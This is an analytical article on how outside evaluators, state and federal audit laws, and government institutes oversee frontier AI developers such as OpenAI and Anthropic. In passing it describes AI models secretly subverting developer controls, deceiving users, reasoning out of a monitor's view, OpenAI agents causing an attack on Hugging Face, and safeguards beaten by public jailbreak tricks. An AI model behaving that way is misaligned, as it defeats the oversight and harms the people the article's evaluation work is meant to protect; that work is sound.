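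OpenAI had not followed that practice in its summer pilot. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents, from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two nonprofits had agreed to these terms, which barred them from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI's terms improved between August and November, since Apollo and Transluce both obtained the right to tell readers when restrictions affect their conclusions.

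### Anthropic's three tiers

An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is so far its only member.

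SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is done. Caution with a new partner is reasonable, but it means Anthropic will read SecureBio's review of its work before deciding whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. Rating agencies were in a similar position when they were paid only if the issuer accepted the rating. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its review. Anthropic could remove the incentive to do so by committing in advance to a date for the move, or by letting someone else decide.

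The most important exclusion for METR may be the model's architecture. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect it, but some design choices directly affect safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, evaluators would find the model harder to monitor and might not know why. According to Reuters' sources, the main difficulty in the negotiations was that the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk can also be what a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

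Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators such as METR are therefore meant to see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The public must then trust METR instead of Anthropic, so the arrangement helps only if METR is more independent.

A month before the terms appeared, Gyges wrote that he thought METR was not independent enough. METR has disclosed close social ties between its staff and employees of AI companies, and an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Gyges also objected that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

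The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, while METR has access only because Anthropic grants it. Still, Gyges was asking whether METR could restrain Anthropic as a regulator would. Even if it can't, it might be useful to regulators, customers and investors, who otherwise have only the company's own account. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) goes too far in the other direction by promising that the company will be unable to silence the evaluators, because Anthropic can remove some of the evidence for METR's conclusions even though it cannot suppress the conclusions themselves.

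### OpenAI's four assessors

Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions or weakens the controls on later models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas of work, which OpenAI has phrased as claims to be tested: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

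METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but the largest run is almost certainly an important one, and METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

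In a pilot, Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. It will use raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and some of its own tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI. He cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that turned down such an offer may be hard to influence, but its work for OpenAI is closer to consulting than to outside evaluation.

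Under an unusual restriction in its terms, Apollo can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend while a new model was in use. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo finds it in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

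There is a reasonable case for the rule, since the engineer might have misremembered or meant a different model, and a careless remark should not become a published finding. But Apollo needs records to confirm the story independently, and OpenAI limits the records Apollo can see to agreed claims, models and periods. If the weekend fell outside the agreed period, Apollo could neither check the story nor publish it.

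### Less than an employee would see

Many AI safety researchers responded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing." None could read the company's internal Slack messages.

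Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz was more favourable. He welcomed the choice of partners and the questions they would study, and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but he agreed that the programme fell short of the September pledge.

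OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and can use a set process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

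Much of this can be true without meeting Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Anthropic had published an example of such access a month before OpenAI's announcement. Transluce states that the access in its own pilot "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

Limits on access can distort a report more than redactions can, because they are harder to notice. An evaluator knows what a developer has removed from a draft and can object. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it can only request what it knows exists. An outsider usually finds out about an abandoned test or an embarrassing memo because somebody mentions it, which is less likely when the outsider can talk only to approved contacts and has no access to Slack.

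### Employees who talk to evaluators

OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them link the dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on confidential information.

The two accounts could both be true. Almost anything useful that an employee could tell an evaluator is confidential, so an unapproved conversation may break the rules whatever its purpose. To find out whether OpenAI treated the two former employees differently because they talked to evaluators, an investigator would need to know how it treated employees who disclosed equally sensitive information to someone else. If it normally gave those employees a warning, the two former employees' explanation would be much more convincing.

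Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees now have reason to be careful. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could not report that a manager ignored a test result without the company knowing. Anthropic's approach is better because it encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Both companies would benefit from a written rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator, with protection for those who follow it.

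### No threshold and no power to stop a release

The published terms set no threshold for passing and give evaluators no power to stop or delay a release. An unpublished clause might do either, but either company would have had good reason to announce such a concession. The agreements therefore provide for outside evaluation but do not create a pass/fail regime.

Apollo's four claims come closest to a threshold. A single confirmed case would refute the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. The claim that training did not encourage subversion is vaguer, because a large training run might accidentally reward subversion a few times in a million attempts. OpenAI and Apollo could have stated in advance how many cases would count against the claim and what OpenAI would then do.

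A refuted claim could still have an indirect effect. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, the structured documentation it wants for frontier training runs. A finding by Apollo might leave a gap in a safety case, but OpenAI's own staff and leadership would decide whether the gap was serious enough to stop anything.

An evaluator's report may also matter to people outside the company. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Lawyers in such a case would be interested in an unfavourable report. Publication therefore puts some pressure on a developer, but it also gives the developer another reason to want damaging details removed.

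It is not clear that evaluators should have a veto at this stage. They are small, unelected private organisations with immature methods, and they would wrongly fail some models. They would also face much heavier pressure than they do now if they could block a product worth billions of dollars. A weaker rule would avoid most of these problems. After a serious finding, the company could release the model only once its board had published a written response.

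### From discovery to publication

Transluce's terms are detailed enough to trace what would happen to an unfavorable finding. Suppose Transluce reads 1,000 transcripts and finds 40 in which the model deceived a user, but OpenAI's test flagged only 20 of those 40. The test would have missed half of the deceptive transcripts.

| Stage | What Transluce can do | Where OpenAI can act |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Propose staff | Approves each person and decides which models and tests they can see |
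| Discovery | Read transcripts and chains of thought, and run some of its own tests | Has already selected the material |
| Confirmation | Ask for more access, and later publish what it asked for and the answer | Grants or refuses the request |
| Draft report | Write its own conclusions | Reads the report before release and requests redactions |
| Dispute | Appeal to executives and the board's safety committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly | Its contact person hears the complaint first, then its executives |
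| Publication | Publish, and disclose restrictions that meaningfully affected the conclusions | Can keep out results about internal-only models |
| Afterwards | Give the committee the complete findings | Decides whether to change the test or the model |

Transluce would first want to know whether the problem extends beyond those 1,000 transcripts, so it might ask for another 10,000 or for the records of an older test. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can publish the refusal, but its finding will still cover only the original transcripts, and OpenAI can fairly answer that the sample was small.

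Transluce can publish its result, subject to redaction, if the model that produced the transcripts is already on sale. If OpenAI uses the model only internally, Transluce can't publish the result at all. It could repeat the work on a released model, but the newer internal model may have learned to deceive in ways that the released one has not. The repeat might then find nothing, and the published report would contain only the reassuring result. OpenAI has some reason to keep unreleased models secret, but the public knows least about these models, and they can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

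If the finding can be published, OpenAI sees the report first. It can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which covers nearly everything about an internal test. OpenAI might ask Transluce to take out the name of the test, the examples and the two counts. Readers would then learn that one of the company's tests misses a meaningful share of deceptive behaviour, but not whether that share was 10%, 50% or 90%. They would still know that OpenAI had removed something important.

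Transluce can contest a redaction, first with its contact person and then with OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The published terms do not specify who decides if the two sides still disagree. The committee also receives the complete findings. This is the best protection in the agreement, because OpenAI's managers cannot keep the counts from the people who oversee them. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the terms do not require it to act or to make its decisions public.

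Throughout the process, Transluce will be hoping for the broader access that it and OpenAI have discussed for 2027. That hope can put pressure on Transluce even if OpenAI never mentions it. The pressure would have been lower if the two had agreed on the next assessment before the first report was due.

### What evaluators had published by December

Evaluators have managed to publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey behind the conclusion provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which is the best evidence so far that METR can criticise the company without losing its access.

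The investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR and Redwood published in August, is less reassuring. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

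According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, the report lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is rare direct evidence of access influencing a report. It falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture because it does not show that OpenAI set out to exploit the worry. METR and Redwood deserve credit for disclosing the worry, though readers cannot judge how much it changed the report without seeing the earlier drafts.

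METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows the effect of heavy redaction. METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews.

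METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. One measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

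Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more damaging, because another expert who saw the evidence might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

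Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, but it supports the same redactions as the first, so an outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted report could check whether each redaction was necessary without revealing anything to competitors.

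The finding was also not clearly bad news for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's critical review in May was therefore a better test of whether Anthropic was willing to accept an unfavourable report.

METR published a companion review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepts that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself.

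METR had access to both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the gap between them in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. In the private one, its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic had not written anything false, and it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested, and readers would not have known this if an outsider had not read both versions.

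Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment included in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR had no power to decide whether it had. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood under the policy, so the company would again judge its own result.

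According to McCandlish, the November reports came from work that began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from those reports, whereas the October agreement limits its redactions to narrow categories. If METR includes much more of its evidence in its first report as an embedded evaluator, the new terms will have made a real difference. The first full results from OpenAI's pilots are also still to come. Transluce's six weeks began in early December and run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March.

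## Private auditors in US law: California, Illinois and Congress

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep giving outside evaluators access, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, and a bill in Congress would license auditors nationally. That bill and one of the California laws grew out of a proposal to let private firms do much of the technical work of regulation under a government licence.

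### Private regulators with a public licence

Scholl compares the proposal to regulatory markets, an idea that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. In these markets, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a model contributes to mass deaths, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers choose among these regulators, which compete to find better or cheaper methods. A regulator that fails to deliver the outcome can lose its licence.

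Fathom, the nonprofit that Andrew Freedman heads, promotes a version built on "independent verification organisations", or IVOs. A developer can choose to seek a certificate from a licensed verifier, and gains partial protection from lawsuits if it gets one. (One of Freedman's colleagues claims in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that they developed the model a decade ago, well before 2023.) Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could also penalise a developer, whereas Fathom's verifiers can only refuse or withdraw the certificate, which, as Scholl points out, cuts off their own income.

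The case for private verifiers starts with the state's lack of expertise. The same op-ed argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. A verifier could hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests when models change, without waiting for a new statute. Freedman also hopes that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl doubts this, because the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics.

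Scholl mainly objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost, as the rating agencies' record suggests. Verifiers could face even more pressure than the agencies did because they would have so few customers. If eight developers needed certificates and four verifiers shared the work equally, each verifier would have two clients, and refusing one a certificate would put half its income at risk. Developers would also have few verifiers to choose from, which would give verifiers some bargaining power if certificates were compulsory.

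Fathom's design guards against careless verifiers by letting the government revoke their licences, but disasters are too rare to show which verifiers should lose them. Suppose the models a careful verifier passes have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those a careless one passes have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance. A government could hardly tell them apart by outcomes alone, so it would have to repeat some of their work.

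### What the states enacted

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

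The comparison below draws on the texts of *SB 813* and *AB 1405* from CalMatters (2026) and of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Auditors that want the state to designate them as IVOs | Anyone who audits the AI controls that state law requires | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
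| Is an audit compulsory? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Left to the parties; the developer may pay | Left to the parties; the developer may pay | The developer chooses and may pay |
| Independence | No control by the developer; no pay tied to results | No conflicting interest; no auditing one's own work; no job talks during the audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; no pay tied to results |
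| Standard | Methods that the auditor proposes | Recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | The Act's duties, including following the developer's own framework |
| What comes out | A yearly report to the state on the auditor's methods and funding | A register of auditors; the findings go to the developer | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, for the public |
| After an adverse finding | Nothing specified | Suggested remedies, where appropriate | A possible civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

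None of these laws creates a pass/fail test for AI models. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't license them. The two California laws regulate auditors, whom the state will designate and register, but no developer has to hire one.

### How California's legal shield disappeared

The 2025 versions of SB 813 were much closer to Fathom's model. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. Under those versions, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that did not meet their requirements. This would have been a voluntary pass/fail regime, with legal protection as the reward for passing.

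The protection shrank in stages. At first, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury could escape liability by proving that a designated body had certified the model. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted law contains neither provision. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

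Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion claim that it has a 50% chance of losing, for an expected loss of $500 million. A certificate that gave it a defence that always worked would be worth $500 million. If the certificate instead created a presumption of reasonable care that cut the chance of losing to 20%, it would be worth $300 million. If an audit served only as evidence and cut the chance to 45%, it would be worth $50 million. The more the certificate is worth, the more reason the developer has to look for a lenient verifier. A certificate that brought legal protection would be valuable even if nobody believed it, as AAA ratings were when regulations rewarded them.

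Dropping the shield was therefore sensible, because nobody yet knows whether the verifiers will be any good, but it also removed developers' main reason to volunteer. The remaining clause is oddly worded. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention the auditor's findings, which a court would presumably also want to know.

California also dropped the outcomes that verifiers were supposed to check. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, an earlier version would have had a state commission write one set of standards for whether a system met California's legal requirements and another for whether it substantially exceeded them. The enacted law has no commission. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating verifiers, and to convene working groups on standards, with members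 including engineers from competing AI companies. Each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods.

A draft defined an audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum safety, reliability or security requirements. Under the final text, an audit covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law, which could be excellent even if the developer's model is dangerous.

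The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation that consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, weak cybersecurity and other failings. The list does not mention harm from a model the verifier had approved, although the agency could treat that as evidence of incompetence. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, accurately describes the result as a "voluntary flexible framework". The framework could still be useful if other states or large customers accept only designated verifiers.

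### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 has more force. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem.

Its independence rules are the most detailed of the three. They prohibit any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, and they bar auditors from assessing systems they helped build. An audit firm also cannot assign someone to audit a developer if that person worked there on the matters under audit in the previous 12 months.

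An earlier version of the law banned an auditor from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The final law is weaker and bans job talks only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job soon after.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as having met its reporting and independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. Those standards include independence requirements, so accountants still face some scrutiny. But complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board, which may know little about frontier models.

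The auditor must list any gaps in its evidence or access. That list would tell the public a good deal about the kind of audit OpenAI now permits, but under AB 1405 the report goes to the developer, and no one has to publish it.

Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked a group of experts to advise him on the questions these laws leave open. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group was due to recommend in November 2026 whether the most powerful AI developers should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

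### What an Illinois auditor checks

SB 315 defines catastrophic risk more broadly than OpenAI does. The bill covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

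The developer still decides which model capabilities would signal such a risk. It must publish and follow a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards and security. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, but does not have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible.

Auditing developers against their own frameworks rewards vague promises, because a developer that commits only to "appropriate testing" is less likely to fail than one that commits to a precise test. But the frameworks are public, so customers, journalists and rival developers can see if they contain nothing definite. An audit of compliance also guards against a company writing a good policy and quietly ignoring it when a launch is late.

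People who work on these audits disagree about the effect of making them compulsory. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent testing that developers do only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law. Both can be right, since a legal duty would make a developer that now does nothing do more, but might make one that now seeks criticism do less. Illinois's audit duty gives developers little reason to go beyond the minimum.

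### One Illinois audit, from hiring to publication

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases four models in 2028. Its framework promises 300 runs of a biology test before each release, or 1,200 in all. To meet a launch date it stops after 200 runs on one model, so it completes 1,100. It can influence the audit at each of these points:

1. **Writing the framework.** The developer chose the figure of 300 runs. It can reduce the figure to 200 before the next audit, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

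2. **Choosing the auditor.** No public body assigns or approves the firm. The developer can interview five candidates, ask how each would interpret "substantially complied", and hire the most relaxed. It cannot make the fee depend on the result, but it can let the auditor hope for next year's contract, because the Act does not require rotation. The Act also doesn't define a "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm like Accenture, which helps to promote Anthropic's products, could audit that company.

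3. **Rehearsing.** The developer can pay another firm for a private trial audit. This might lead it to run the missing tests, which would be a good result. It might also show the developer which records attract attention, and the Act does not require it to publish the trial.

4. **Controlling access.** The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted ones. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and can restrict notes and copies. An auditor who has to compare thousands of test records from memory could easily miss 100 absent runs. An employee could point them out, but the Act's whistleblower section protects disclosures to the state, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not list the auditor.

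5. **Arguing about the finding.** The developer will point out that it completed 92% of the promised runs. The auditor could answer that one model received only two-thirds of its testing. The Act does not define substantial compliance. It does require the auditor to describe and explain any "material" deviation, so the shortfall could appear in the report even if the overall finding is favourable.

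6. **Commenting on drafts.** Nothing in the Act stops the developer from reading drafts and asking for changes, and the drafts need not become public. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report. If the argument goes badly, the developer might dismiss the auditor before that happens and hire another, although it would still need an audit for the year.

7. **Publishing.** The developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted report. It might remove the number of runs on the ground that details of a biology test endanger public safety. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Readers might then learn of a "deviation in pre-release testing" and nothing more.

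The state may not learn much more than the public. The Act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy of the report. Another clause exempts unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to have some. But the audit section gives them no clear right to demand one.

The attorney general could sue the developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which this developer earns in less than five hours. The Act does not allow Illinois to stop sales of the model, and it sets no penalty for an auditor that overlooks a problem. The main deterrent is likely to be embarrassment, which depends on how much of the report is left unredacted.

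Several simple amendments would help. Illinois could give the attorney general the full report as soon as the auditor signs it, protect employees who talk to the auditor, and require developers to disclose any auditor they dismiss.

### The FRONTIER Act

The bill in Congress would go further than Illinois by licensing the verifiers and having them judge whether a developer's framework is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its full name as the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, Republican of California, and Lori Trahan, Democrat of Massachusetts. They introduced it on 23 July 2026.

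A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license and oversee the verifiers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). "Very large" developers would have to undergo ongoing assessments of whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the cutoff for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue, ten times the Illinois figure. With that cutoff, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue would not need assessment by a licensed verifier. It would still need a yearly third-party audit, according to PolicyRisk, because that duty covers every developer that meets the bill's "frontier" thresholds.

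The bill's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation per day, are much heavier than those in Illinois. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government could seek criminal as well as civil penalties for disobedience.

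This is the American measure closest to a pass/fail regime, because an outsider would compare each framework with a standard the developer did not write. But the power to suspend depends on whether the danger is imminent. A framework could be inadequate for years without producing an emergency, so a bad assessment would not by itself stop a release.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so the requirements can change along with models and good practice. A verifier could also reject a promise of "appropriate testing", which an Illinois auditor might have to accept.

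That flexibility also gives developers more to gain from shopping for a verifier. Two honest auditors will usually agree on whether a company completed 300 test runs, but may differ widely on whether 300 runs are enough. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, issuers gain most from shopping when honest assessors disagree most. Fathom, which welcomed the bill, describes its aim as a "competitive marketplace" of verifiers. If developers can choose their verifier, the under secretary will need to compare verifiers' judgements and investigate any verifier that approves unusually weak frameworks.

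An earlier draft released by Obernolte and Trahan in June would have required audits twice a year and protected verifiers from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Verifiers might need some protection to report bad news about wealthy clients. Protecting careless approvals as well would be a mistake, because the fear of lawsuits is one of the few pressures on a verifier that does not come from the developer. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics called the draft's auditing rules aggressive.

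The bill's effect on state laws may be the most contentious question. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. One national standard would spare developers duplicate audits and require verifiers to be licensed. However, it could also end the Illinois audits before anyone knew whether they worked. The Illinois Act offers a gentler solution, which is to let developers comply through a federal law with audit requirements at least as strict as its own.

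The bill went mainly to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was not yet clear what form Congress's work on AI would take. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

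### The White House accord

In a voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, six AI companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not provide for public licensing of the auditor or penalties for breaking the pledge.

Illinois law might give the pledge a little legal force. From January 2027, the state bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A signatory that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit of those risks could face a penalty, but failing to hire an auditor would not itself break that rule.

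## Testing by public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union

The White House accord relies on private auditors, but governments also test frontier models themselves. Developers do not pay government testers, so the testers need not share the rating agencies' fear of losing a client. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two other reasons for public testing: developers' own tests follow no common standard, and some tests for national security threats require secret knowledge that only governments have.

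Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decision by ministers, not an Act of Parliament | Directives from the commerce secretary | The EU AI Act |
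| Resources | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | $10 million a year | Projected staff and budget that one study called inadequate |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand access to models |
| Publication | Depends on its terms with the developer | Depends on its terms with the developer and, since June 2026, on the White House | No veto for the developer, but the law protects trade secrets |
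| Power over a release | None | None | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the American budget and puts it at about an eighth of the British one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

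If each institute tested 20 models a year and spent its whole budget on them, CAISI would have $500,000 per model and UK AISI about $4 million. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that lower-budget tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded tester is therefore more likely to give a false pass, even if nobody tries to influence it.

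### What two evaluations led to

In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that publicly known tricks usually defeated its safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings in November. Neither institute could order Anthropic to fix the safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses at the time, so the result does not show that Anthropic was unusually careless.

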